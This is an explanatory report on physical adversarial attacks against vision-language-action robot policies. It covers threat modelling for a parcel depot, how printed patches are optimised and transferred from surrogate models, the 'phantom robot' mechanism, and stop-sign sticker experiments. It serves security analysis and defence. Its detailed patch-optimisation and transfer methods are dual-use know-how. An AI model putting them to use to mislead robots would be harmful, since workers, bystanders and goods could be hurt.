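# Attacks on learned robots through their physical surroundings: evidence, site security, auditing and liability

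## How a learned robot policy works and why its surroundings are an input

A learned robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images and other inputs into robot movements. Engineers collect examples, usually recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, and train the model to produce the movement that went with each image, rather than programming the movements in advance. Much current research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are learned policies that take images and a written instruction and output actions. A VLA is built on a model that already handles pictures and text together.

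Camera images drive the robot's movements, so a person can change those movements by changing the scene in front of the camera, without touching the robot or its software. A printed pattern, a sign or an altered object may be enough. Researchers first showed this kind of attack on image classifiers, including some that recognise road signs, and since 2024 they have shown it on VLAs. To judge how serious such an attack is, one has to know how the robot turns images into movements.

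### One control step

Suppose a robot arm at a packing bench has been instructed to put a mug in a tray. At the start of each step, the software collects its inputs. An external camera on a stand or a wall photographs the whole bench. Many robots also have a wrist camera beside the gripper, and the mug grows larger in its picture as the arm approaches. Sensors in the joints measure each joint's angle. Not every VLA uses all of these inputs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, ran their real arm with a single webcam fixed at shoulder height.

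A visual encoder, a neural network for images, converts each picture into a few hundred lists of numbers, roughly one for each small square of the picture. The language backbone, a large language model like those behind chatbots, then processes these lists together with the words of the instruction. Training has linked words to what appears in pictures, so the word "mug" in an instruction gives more influence to the squares that contain the mug.

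The output is an action. For the seven-number format that Wang and colleagues studied, it has this form:

A = (ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper)

The first three numbers shift the gripper along three axes, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. OpenVLA, the open-source model in their experiments, divides the permitted range of each movement into 256 equal bins and outputs a bin for each, much as a language model outputs the next word. Neighbouring bins are so close together that an error of one bin barely changes the motion, and only a large or repeated error can make the robot fail its task.

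Other VLAs compute continuous values instead of bins. Many also output a short sequence of actions, perhaps a second's worth, and the arm carries out some or all of it before the software processes another picture. This makes the motion smoother, but a single bad picture can then determine a longer stretch of movement.

An ordinary controller turns the action into motor commands. This stage accounts for the robot's current state and physical constraints, according to *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large pretrained models. So a controller can reject a movement the arm can't make, but it can't detect when a feasible movement leads to the wrong object.

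### The closed loop

Once the arm has moved, the next picture is different, and the policy computes its next action from it. The cycle repeats dozens or hundreds of times before the mug reaches the tray. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes this cycle in its definition of the field, which covers systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world "through continuous feedback".

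Feedback can cure an error or feed it. A toy calculation shows how much turns on which of the two happens. Let *e* be the distance between where the gripper is and where it should be. Let *b* be the fresh error that each step adds, and let *k* be the share of the existing distance that the policy removes at each step. Then:

e(next) = (1 − k) × e + b

If the fresh error *b* is 2 millimetres per step and *k* is one half, the distance levels off at *b*/*k*, or 4 millimetres, and the gripper still closes on the mug. If *b* is the same but *k* is zero, the distance reaches 100 millimetres after 50 steps and the gripper misses the mug.

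In real policies *k* is not constant, and there is reason to expect it to fall as the arm drifts, because the policies learned from demonstrations that mostly kept the arm near the right path. Far from that path, the pictures look unlike anything in the training data. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, today's most advanced VLA-driven robots are highly likely to fail on anything outside their training data. A small error can therefore carry the arm into positions where the next correction is worse.

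A printed pattern taped to the bench can affect both parts of the equation. It stays in the external camera's picture at every step, so the errors it causes can push the same way each time, whereas ordinary errors partly cancel. It can also lower *k*, because the policy estimates the remaining distance from pictures that contain the pattern. Wang and colleagues plotted attacked and unattacked arm paths side by side, and write that errors in one dimension tend to "propagate and magnify over time". If a pattern crosses the view only briefly, say on the shirt of someone walking past, the loop may recover.

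Joint readings give the gripper's position accurately, and a poster can't alter them. But they contain no information about where the mug is, which the policy can get only from its cameras.

### Planners and fixed paths

Some robots use a vision-language planner, a vision-language model that outputs a plan in words or code for a separate controller to carry out. Given the bench and the mug, it might output four lines: locate the mug, grasp it, move above the tray, release. In Gong and colleagues' scheme, the planner covers only the planning stage, while a VLA covers both planning and the policy that produces each movement. In an industrial example from October 2026, the founder of the automation start-up MicroFactory described a customer project in which a general-purpose model generated the control plan and dedicated programs carried out the work, according to 钛媒体's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*.

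The two designs fail differently. A misled planner tends to produce a wrong plan that the controller then executes well, such as carefully delivering the mug to the wrong tray. A misled VLA may also produce a wrong plan, but it can produce bad motion too, such as drifting to one side or opening the gripper early. Another program can check a planner's text output before anything moves, whereas a VLA's stream of seven-number actions is much harder to check. Some robots combine the designs, with a planner that passes short instructions to a VLA, and these robots can fail in both ways.

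A conventional industrial robot, by contrast, repeats a path that an engineer programmed, and in its simplest form it has no camera. If someone moves the mug five centimetres, the robot will miss it, and a pattern taped to the bench does not affect it. Gong and colleagues call such machines the first generation, which is precise but cannot adapt. Their second generation computes its movements from explicit mathematical models of the robot and its environment, and their third is built on large pretrained models. A person inspecting a site cannot tell a robot's generation from its appearance and has to ask about the software. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their VLA on a Universal Robots UR10e, a standard industrial arm that elsewhere repeats fixed paths.

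### Where such robots work in late 2026

Published counts suggest that robots handling objects under a learned policy at real workplaces number in the thousands, mostly in warehouses, with fewer in factories, shops and public venues, but none measures that number directly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put the world's stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, and that year's shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000, but neither figure separates out learned policies. Amazon has more than a million robots, most of which carry things; only a few thousand are arms that grasp items, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the company's robotics vice president. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, reported in December that a 62-billion-parameter Amazon model was running on 500 robots. The robotics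 firm Nomagic says that its VLA works in live warehouses, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, counts over 300 robots from the firm Telexistence with Japanese convenience-store chains, though some may not run on a learned policy. Counts of humanoid shipments conflict. HumanoidMegaHub cites a Counterpoint Research total of more than 38,000 for the first three quarters of 2026, which fits the 22,000 for the first half in Yu (2026), *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. But Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, relay a Chinese industry count of over 40,000 from China alone in the same half. Shipments also overstate the number of robots at work. One manufacturer's founder estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were new in 2025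 but only the low thousands work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The *Ledger* treats a warehouse in Georgia as the only customer-confirmed deployment, and the robot maker's slides list three machines there. The warehouse's operator, GXO, plans to add up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, subject to trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

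### An input that nobody has authenticated

A warehouse computer can cryptographically sign the orders it sends a robot, and the robot's software can reject unsigned ones, but light reflected from a poster carries no signature. The camera records whatever is in view, no matter who put it there, and the policy computes an action from the image.

Ordinary computer security, such as encrypting the link from the camera and locking down the computer that runs the policy, helps against an intruder who wants to replace the images. It does not protect against someone who alters the scene itself, because the camera's picture of that scene is genuine. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore place the start of the attack surface at the "sensory boundary". They note that a misclassified object can lead to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and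 dangerous actions.

Every part of the picture passes through the encoder and can affect the policy's output. Training pushes the policy to disregard everything except the mug, the tray and the gripper, but doesn't guarantee that it will. As a control for their attacks, Wang and colleagues placed a patch of random noise where it covered neither the objects nor the robot. In one group of ten simulated tasks, the share of failed trials rose from 15.3% to 28.8%, while in another group it rose only from 20.8% to 21.0%. Results also varied widely between tasks within a group, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight. Still, something irrelevant at the edge of the scene can matter a good deal for one task and hardly at all for another, and nobody can tell which by looking at the bench.

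### The vocabulary of attacks

In the mug and tray example, an attacker could tape a printed pattern to the edge of the bench. A pattern computed to make the model err when a camera records it is called an adversarial patch. Taping it to the bench is a physical attack because it changes the scene. A digital attack changes the pixel values after the camera has produced them, which requires access to the robot's data.

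Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate how each change in the picture would alter the action. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gong and colleagues add a grey-box level for partial access. Because OpenVLA is open source, anyone who can identify an unmodified copy of it in a robot already has white-box access.

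An attacker who cannot inspect the robot's model may design the patch on a surrogate, a similar model that the attacker can inspect. If the patch also works on the robot's model, the attack transfers. An attack is also said to transfer when it works on a new task or in a new scene, such as when a patch designed around the mug still works as the robot picks up a box. The strength of a transfer claim therefore depends on how much the model, task or scene changed. Wang and colleagues tested patches on models trained on other groups of tasks, but all of those models were versions of OpenVLA, which differ less from one another than OpenVLA does from another company's private model.

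Two rates measure the outcome, and papers do not always distinguish between them. The task failure rate is the share of trials in which the robot does not complete its task, with or without an attack. The attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their stated goal. For example, an attacker might want the mug to land to the left of the tray. In 100 trials with the patch, the mug misses the tray 60 times, and in 25 of those it lands on the left. The task failure rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%. If the attacker had only wanted to stop the mug from reaching the tray, the attack success rate would also have been 60%.

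Both numbers need a baseline, because learned policies often fail even when nobody is attacking them. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the average task failure rate was 23.5% with no patch and 28.3% with the random patch. Robots also fail in real deployments and trials. Amazon's Vulcan arm succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) to extract an item in early 2025, according to 虎嗅网. The robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

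A random-patch control, which is a trial with a meaningless printed pattern, separates the effect of the attack from that of clutter. If the robot with the mug fails 28 times in 100 beside such a pattern and 60 times in 100 beside the adversarial patch, the attacker's design accounts for 32 of the 60 failures.

The definitions matter for the main physical result of Wang and colleagues, who describe it in two ways. In their introduction they call 43% a rise in the task failure rate on a real arm, but in their results section they give "exceeding 43%" as an attack success rate, measured over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. If the figure is a rise in failures, the patch added 43 percentage points to the arm's existing failure rate. If it is an attack success rate and the attacker's goal was any failure, it may include trials that the arm would have failed without the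 patch.

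## Who could alter what the robot sees

A printed pattern matters at a site only if someone who might want to use it can put it in front of a camera. A threat model is a written account of who can put something in view, what they can change there and for how long, what they might want, and what they would need to know. For a single robot, it can fit on two pages.

In a hypothetical but ordinary parcel depot, a robot arm stands beside a conveyor belt. A scanner reads each parcel's barcode, the depot's software sends an instruction such as "put the parcel in bin 7", and a VLA moves the arm. One camera hangs over the belt and another sits beside the gripper. The integrator, the firm that built the installation, started with an open-weight VLA, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It then fine-tuned the model by training it further on recordings of the depot's parcels. A fence surrounds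 the arm, staff wheel the full bins away, and a visitors' walkway runs along the far wall.

### Access

The easiest way to start is for the deployer to save a frame from each camera at several times of day, mark every surface that appears, and note who can touch each one. Surfaces that no camera records can be left off the list. The frames often include surfaces nobody meant to capture, and at the depot the overhead camera might show a strip of the visitors' walkway. Gong and colleagues note that visibility, placement and viewpoint all limit visual attacks, so some visible surfaces are more useful to an attacker than others. For example, a poster that is seen at an angle and fills only a few pixels at the edge of the frame is a poor place for a patch.

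Cleaners and maintenance contractors have the widest access. They go inside the fence when the arm is off, often alone, and can reach the belt frame, walls, lamps, lenses and gripper. A sticker on the gripper would appear in the same place and at nearly the same size in every picture from the wrist camera. Anything they leave behind could stay there for weeks before someone removes it.

Someone who posts a parcel never enters the depot, but the depot brings the parcel to within a few centimetres of the robot's wrist camera. The sender can choose how all six sides look, but can affect the robot only for the few seconds the arm takes to move the parcel. Gong and colleagues describe Tex3D, an attack that computes a texture for the surface of the object the robot handles, so an attack need not look like a patch stuck on a box. A packaging supplier has the same kind of access on a larger scale,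 because its tape or cartons may be used on thousands of parcels.

Visitors bring clothes, bags and umbrellas. Gong and colleagues describe FlyTrap, a patterned umbrella that makes a target-tracking drone fly closer to the person holding it. At the depot, a visitor is in the overhead camera's view for a minute or two and is far from the parcels. People outside the building can change only the light, for instance by shining a flashlight through an open loading door. Li and colleagues include flashlights among the means of physical attack.

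Employees can do nearly all of this. They also know which lamp flickers and when the supervisor goes to lunch.

### Goals

An attacker may want to stop the work, redirect it to another object or place, damage goods, or injure someone. A threat model should treat these goals separately because some are much harder to achieve than others.

Stopping the robot's work is the easiest goal for an attacker, because almost any wrong movement will do if it happens often enough. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes one such attack, in which a single patch causes the task to fail across many scenes.

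Redirecting a robot is harder than making it fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches that, whenever they are in view, push a VLA towards an action the attacker chooses, but this doesn't necessarily let the attacker choose the outcome. A patch that makes the arm move left at every step will probably spoil the delivery to bin 7. To put the parcel in bin 3 instead, the arm has to move left, stop above the bin and then open the gripper, so the attacker needs different actions at different moments.

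A single wrong action at a bad moment, such as opening the gripper a metre above the floor, may be enough to cause damage. For someone to be injured, they must be within reach of a movement fast or forceful enough to hurt them, and the safety functions that should stop the arm whatever the policy outputs must be missing or inadequate. That combination is unlikely when the robot is fenced off, but more plausible where robots and people share a space.

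An attacker may also have an easier way to get the same result. A thief on the staff can lift a parcel out of a bin, and a sender who wants a parcel to go to another town can write that town's address on it. Computed patches make most sense for someone who can't use the simple method or who wants the result to look like a malfunction.

### What the attacker has to know

Some attacks require no knowledge of the model. Gong and colleagues list seven representative visual attacks on the models inside robots. Three need white-box access, two need black-box access, and two need no access because they use readable words on signs or objects. A later section covers these last two.

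Black-box access is less common at a real site than the term suggests. In the black-box version of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attacker submits pictures and instructions to the robot's own policy and observes the actions it returns. The integrator's staff could do that, and perhaps another customer with the same product could too, but a parcel sender could not.

An open-weight model gives outsiders a way around this. The depot's VLA began as a copy of a public model, and fine-tuning may leave much of its image processing intact. An attacker can therefore use the public model as a surrogate. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* that a patch computed on a public model is likely to work on a model fine-tuned from it, even if the attacker has never seen the new parameters or private training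 data.

Simulations provide good evidence that a patch computed on a surrogate model can work against another model, provided the two are closely related. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch computed on OpenVLA cut the success rate of a fine-tuned variant from 98.25% to 5.75%. With older patch designs, the same variant still succeeded in 41% to 69% of trials, so how well a patch transfers also depends on how it is designed.

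Patches computed on models less closely related to the target have worked less well. In *Manipulation Facing Threats*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) computed patches on general vision-language models, the kind from which developers build VLAs, and tested them in simulation on a VLA called LLaRA. On most of the 14 tasks, these patches added fewer than ten percentage points to the failure rate, whereas white-box patches raised it to 63% or more on every task. Attack methods improved between the two studies, so the difference in their results may not be due to the surrogates alone.

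Keeping a model private does not necessarily make it safe either. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed an attack that requires only the parameters of the VLA's image and text encoders. The attacker doesn't need access to the language backbone or need to know which arm the model controls. Many VLAs use public visual encoders, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP (Wang, Xu and Li). Even if a company keeps such a VLA secret, anyone can download its visual encoder, which is part of what this attack requires. Fine-tuning may have altered the company's copy, however. Li and colleagues warn that weaknesses in such shared encoders carry over to every system built on them.

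The deployer should therefore ask the integrator which model the VLA started from and which encoders it contains. If the starting model is public, the threat model should include a skilled attacker who has something close to a copy of the VLA. Withholding the starting model's name may slow that attacker down, but it may already have been published, for example in a press release.

The attacker also benefits from knowing where the cameras are, how large the patch will appear and what the lighting is like. A cleaner can see all this. A sender has to guess, although a tracked parcel's scan history may show that it was misrouted. Someone who can compute a patch but can't enter the depot could email it to someone with access.

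### What people have done to robots in public

People have interfered with robots in public by much cruder means. In July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The group opposed the expansion of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise. A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles one Saturday night and watched them stop three cars. On their best night that week they stopped about ten. Company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes to free a car.

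The group used abandoned cones that it picked up around the city. It did not need to understand the software correctly to stop the cars. Mission Local wrote that the cars take cones as a sign of an emergency, and a Waymo spokesperson replied that this was incorrect, but the cars stopped anyway. The group stopped them partly for publicity. An organiser told NPR that the group had thought cones on driverless cars would make "a funny image that could captivate people".

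Cones were used again in Denver in 2026, where police believe one man has egged Waymo cars about 30 times since the service opened in September, sometimes blocking them with cones and his own car (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Waymo puts its cleaning costs at up to $2,000 and also had to take cars out of service. The man's car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, so Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, suggests he may have a grudge against driverless cabs. This motive is a guess, but a threat model should list people whose income the robot threatens.

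People have treated delivery robots similarly. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police arrested a 78-year-old woman in October 2026 after she had made a habit of standing in front of the robots. *Delivery robots are under attack* (2026), an episode of a consumer technology show, also mentions people kicking them.

Some attacks on robotaxis have been far more dangerous. The AI Incident Database records that in May 2026 vandals smashed a Waymo while a rider was trapped inside. The rider reported a possible cut from the glass. Such attacks can hurt people without misleading the vehicle's software.

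None of these incidents involved a computed patch, but that doesn't show that nobody has used one on a working robot. Anyone in the street can see a cone on a bonnet, whereas a robot that drops a parcel because of a sticker appears to have made an ordinary mistake. Learned robots fail often enough without an attacker that few operators would look for a sticker.

The incidents show that some people will interfere with robots repeatedly, in the open and for little or no money, using whatever is at hand. A deployer whose robot works in a public place should expect blocking and vandalism before any computed attack. A fenced depot is different because fewer people can reach the robot, and the deployer knows most of them by name.

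### The depot, worked through

The table applies this to the parcel-sorting arm. Its priorities are judgements about an invented site, based on how likely an attempt is and how much harm it could do.

| Attacker | Access | Likely effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner or maintenance contractor | Belt frame, walls, lamps, lenses and gripper, for hours and often alone | Extra failures on every shift until someone finds the cause; possible injury during maintenance | High |
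| Employee | The same surfaces, plus knowledge of the cameras and routines | Stoppages, damaged goods, theft | High for simple sabotage, low for patches |
| Parcel sender | Every side of one parcel, close to the wrist camera for seconds | One parcel in the wrong bin or on the floor | Medium |
| Packaging supplier | Tape and cartons on thousands of parcels, for months | Extra failures on one type of parcel, more probably by accident | Medium |
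| Visitor | Clothing and bags at the edge of one picture, for minutes | A few failed picks at most | Low |
| Person outside the building | Light through an open door | Brief disturbance | Low |

The cleaner ranks above the sender mainly because a sticker on the belt frame stays in view longer than an altered parcel. Suppose the arm handles 8,000 parcels a day. A sender who posts 20 altered parcels can spoil 20 picks, or 0.25% of the day's work, unless one of them jams the belt. The sticker is in view for all 8,000 picks. If it causes one extra failure in every 20, it spoils 400 picks a day until someone peels it off. The sender still ranks above the visitor because anyone can post a parcel and the depot can't vet them all.

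Employees get a split rating because they have easier ways to disrupt the robot. An employee who wants to stop the arm can press the emergency stop, so a patch offers little beyond deniability. The main worry about the supplier is that it might innocently switch to a tape with a busy pattern that was not in the policy's training data.

Injury appears only in the cleaner's row, because the fence keeps people out of the arm's reach during normal work. Maintenance can remove that protection, such as when a technician opens the gate and stands within reach of the arm to test it at low speed. A sticker that someone left the week before would still be in the camera's view.

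The order would change if the same arm worked behind an open parcel counter in a shop. Customers could touch the parcels and the counter, and stand in the camera's view all day. Members of the public would rank first in the table instead of last, and the most likely problem would be someone blocking the arm or covering its camera with a coat.

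## Why a printed patch can change a robot's actions

The depot estimate assumed that a sticker on the belt frame could spoil one pick in 20. To do that, the sticker's pattern has to change the numbers the policy outputs, and keep doing so as the arm and parcels move and the light changes.

### Origins in image classification

The technique predates VLAs. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues attacked image classifiers, which give each photograph one label. They photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, it labelled the picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. The pattern did not depend on the scene, so anyone could print and use a pattern that someone else had computed.

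"Adversarial Patch" attributes the attack's success to how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item. A computed pattern can be more salient to the network than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, inserted as a control, worked far less well than the patch. The paper predicts that a patch would do less against a model that labels each object separately, since the model would call the patch a toaster and still recognise the banana. A VLA lacks this protection because the whole picture feeds into a single action.

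Earlier attack images often stopped working when the camera moved. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) solved this with a method called expectation over transformation, which Brown and colleagues adopted. While computing the pattern, the software simulates random changes in angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and it searches for the pattern that works best on average across them. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a classifier label it "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" got that label in 59 of 100 photographs.

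The pattern is not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range of conditions. The range can be widened, but the pattern then generally has to alter the object more.

### The attacker's objective in one line

Most patches in the robot literature solve some version of the same problem:

p* = argmin over p of E[ L( π( A(p, x, l, t) ) ) ]

The attacker chooses the patch that minimises the average loss across scenes, positions, angles and lighting. Here *p* is the colour of each point on the patch, and *x* is a recorded scene with the robot's instruction. *A* inserts the patch into the picture at position *l*, after a change *t* in its angle, size or brightness. The policy π turns the result into an action. The loss *L* gets smaller as the action gets closer to what the attacker wants, and *E* is this loss's average. With white-box access, the attacker can repeatedly adjust each colour slightly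 in the direction that reduces the loss.

When judging a paper, the most important thing to check is what the average covers. If every scene came from one camera position, the patch may work only there. How *A* inserts the patch also matters. Software that pastes a square onto the picture never shows the arm passing in front of it. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a flat sheet, 25 centimetres wide, lying under an object. Their software calculated how the sheet would look from the external and wrist cameras, and hid any part that the arm or an object covered.

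### Ink, resolution and distance

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and Athalye and colleagues found significant colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing. Attackers mainly compensate by adding a loss term, called a non-printability score, that penalises colours the printer can't match, or by including random colour errors among the simulated changes.

Fine detail is also easily lost, because neighbouring colours blend as a patch moves away from the camera or as software shrinks the picture. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this blending weakens an attack. Suppose the overhead camera at the depot covers one metre of belt and the software shrinks its picture to 224 pixels across. Each pixel then covers about 4.5 millimetres, and any finer detail in the print disappears.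 Many attackers therefore add a smoothness penalty, called total variation, which favours gradual changes of colour. Bagley and colleagues went further and built patches from larger blocks of colour.

These limits don't always help the defender. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) restricted a patch to colours measured from real ink and tested it on models that analyse aerial images. The restricted patch reliably did better than an unrestricted one against three of six models that label every pixel from a fixed list of categories, but it did worse against some other models. A deployer therefore shouldn't count on poor printing for protection.

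Viewing angle seems a more dependable limit. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes in 3D from photographs, fixed a patch to an object and rendered it from many viewpoints. The patch often worked only in a narrow set of conditions, which they call its "operational envelope". They also compared predictions with photographs of real printed patches. At close range and a steep angle, the usual method of pasting a transformed patch into a picture could predict high success where the real patch almost never worked. They tested classifiers and object detectors rather than robots, but many robot papers paste patches in the same way.

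### When the output is a movement

Any wrong label is a complete error for a classifier, but OpenVLA can choose the neighbouring bin for a movement without causing harm. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a loss that rewards larger errors. For each number in the action, it pulls the output towards whichever end of the permitted range is further from the correct value. When they attacked the first number, the output moved by 21.0% of the largest possible error on average, compared with 14.1% for an older loss that only pushed the output out of the correct bin. The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker doesn't care where the arm goes. Another of their losses penalises agreement between the arm's direction and the correct one.

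An attacker who wants a particular movement can reward one value instead, such as a steady shift to the left. Wang and colleagues used zero, which should stop the arm moving along or turning about one axis. The effect depends on the task. In simulation, holding the first sideways shift at zero made 99.5% of trials fail, but doing the same to one of the wrist's rotations made only 67.6% fail, probably because many of the tasks hardly need that rotation.

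*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer kind of loss to weaken the link between the words of the instruction and the object they name. The attack also makes the arm's path more curved, and the attacker needs to observe only the beginning of a run.

In the attack Liu and colleagues tested, the attacker moves the patch to choose which object the robot mishandles. In tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch under the second. In 87% to 90% of the failed trials, the robot had already dealt with the first object. The same patch had much less effect elsewhere on the table. This is good evidence that the patch's position matters, but weaker evidence that its computed pattern does, because the two-object test had no random-patch control. In the group of tasks from which that test was drawn,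 even a meaningless pattern under the first object cut success by 16 to 51 percentage points, depending on the policy.

To make a robot pick up a different object, a patch must cause a different movement at each step. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a method that tracks how the robot moves in response to the current patch, calculates how it could reach the other object from each new position, and updates the patch to cause those movements. On a real robot arm, the printed patch made the robot pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials.

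### Why a patch may work on another model

If an attacker measures the loss on a model's actions, the patch is tied to how that model expresses actions. *VLA-Hijack* points out that Wang and colleagues' losses can't be computed on UniVLA, another VLA, because UniVLA doesn't express actions in OpenVLA's bins. An attacker can avoid this problem by measuring the loss earlier, on the lists of numbers, called features, that the visual encoder outputs. The attacker then looks for a patch that moves these features as far as possible from their normal values.

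*When Robots Obey the Patch* gives a mathematical argument for why such a patch should transfer. It assumes that a fixed table of weights, *M*, roughly converts the surrogate's features into the target's:

target features = surrogate features × M + e

The remainder *e* is whatever the conversion misses. Suppose adding the patch shifts the surrogate's features by a distance *d*, and changes *e* by at most ε. Let σ be the smallest factor by which *M* can scale any shift. The converted shift is then at least σ × *d* long, and the change in *e* can cancel at most ε of it:

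shift in target features ≥ σ × d − ε

If *d* is 10, σ is 0.5 and ε is 2, the target's features must move by at least 3. If σ is 0.1 instead, the bound is −1, which rules nothing out because a distance can't be negative.

The argument therefore depends on σ and ε, and the evidence for them is indirect. A linear conversion accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and some directions matched almost perfectly, but σ depends on the worst-matched direction. The paper infers that the models share a "low-dimensional subspace", which suggests that some shifts in the surrogate have little counterpart in the target. It is safer to conclude only that shifts along the shared directions probably carry over. Even those shifts may not change the action much.

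Experiments give the idea some support. In simulation, a model fine-tuned from OpenVLA succeeded in 97% of trials without a patch and 61.5% with the full attack. When the researchers removed the attack's terms that shift the features, success rose to 85.75%.

A shared encoder can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues measured their loss just before the model outputs the action. They computed the patch on FastWAM, a policy that draws on predictions of how the scene will change, and tested it on π0, a VLA with a different design. Average success on π0 fell from 93% to about 25%. They also adapted the method from *When Robots Obey the Patch* to FastWAM, and the resulting patch lowered success on π0 to 49%.

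### The phantom robot

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although the loss did not reward that resemblance. They suggested that VLAs learn from a narrow range of robots and camera views, so the arm's appearance has an unusually strong influence on their actions.

*VLA-Hijack* offers a more specific explanation, which is that the model mistakes the patch for its own gripper. The model has to find its gripper in the picture before it can compute a movement towards the mug. Suppose the gripper is 30 centimetres to the left of the mug and the patch is 20 centimetres to the right. A model that makes this mistake will move the arm left, away from the mug. The patch stays where it is, so the model computes the same movement from the next picture, and feedback never corrects the error.

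A simple control supports this account. An ordinary picture of a robot arm, with no computed pattern, raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate from 16% to 66%, while random noise raised it to 27%. The same picture barely affected CronusVLA, a third VLA. The effect of the full *VLA-Hijack* patch, which also suppresses the features of the real arm, varied just as much between models. On one group of tasks, it raised UniVLA's failure rate from 5.6% to 100% but CronusVLA's only from 7.6% to 12.4%. Models evidently differ in how much they depend on images of the robot's own arm.

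Wang, Xu and Li measured how closely the model's features for each square of the picture resembled its features for a robot, and found a strong resemblance where the patch was. They call this a "phantom robot". Patches from *When Robots Obey the Patch* had a similar effect, even though that paper says its patch "avoids object mimicry". Both can be true because a pattern that looks abstract to a person can still produce robot-like features in the model. An inspector who finds a sticker therefore can't dismiss it just because it looks nothing like a robot arm.

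They also tested whether the effect matters by requiring a patch to leave the real robot's features intact, which weakened the attack to about the level of random noise. This is good evidence that the attack works by disturbing how the model perceives the real arm. It is less direct evidence about the phantom, because the requirement applied to the squares showing the real robot and not to those under the patch. More direct evidence about the phantom comes from adding the image of a second arm to the scene, which cut OpenVLA's success on one group of tasks from 78% to 6%, and π0's from 95% to 59%. π0's success may have fallen less because it also receives joint readings, whereas OpenVLA receives only the picture and the instruction.

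Wang, Xu and Li based a defence on this finding, but they acknowledge that some attacks may change a model's perception of an object but not of the robot. Liu and colleagues' patch, which works best directly under the object, may be one such attack.

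## Evidence from road signs and driving

Researchers have moved from testing printed attacks on road signs in single photographs to testing them on cars sold to the public. Early success rates were high, but most fell when researchers tested more than the vision model, for reasons that are also relevant to robots.

Model-level success is the share of pictures in which the vision model makes the error the attacker wants. System-level success is the share of drives in which the vehicle does the wrong thing, such as running a stop sign, or shows the driver false information on its dashboard. An attack can have a high model-level success rate and a system-level rate of zero.

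### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known experiment is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers were shaped to pass for graffiti or street art. The classifier was a small network the team had built, and they had white-box access to it. It sorted 17 kinds of US sign with 91% accuracy.

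The team first photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. The classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 pictures. A second sticker design, made to look like graffitied words, worked from only 10 of the positions. The team then filmed the first design with a smartphone on a car that approached at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The classifier misread the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames. It read a clean sign correctly throughout, so the stickers caused the errors, but the team reported no control test with random patches.

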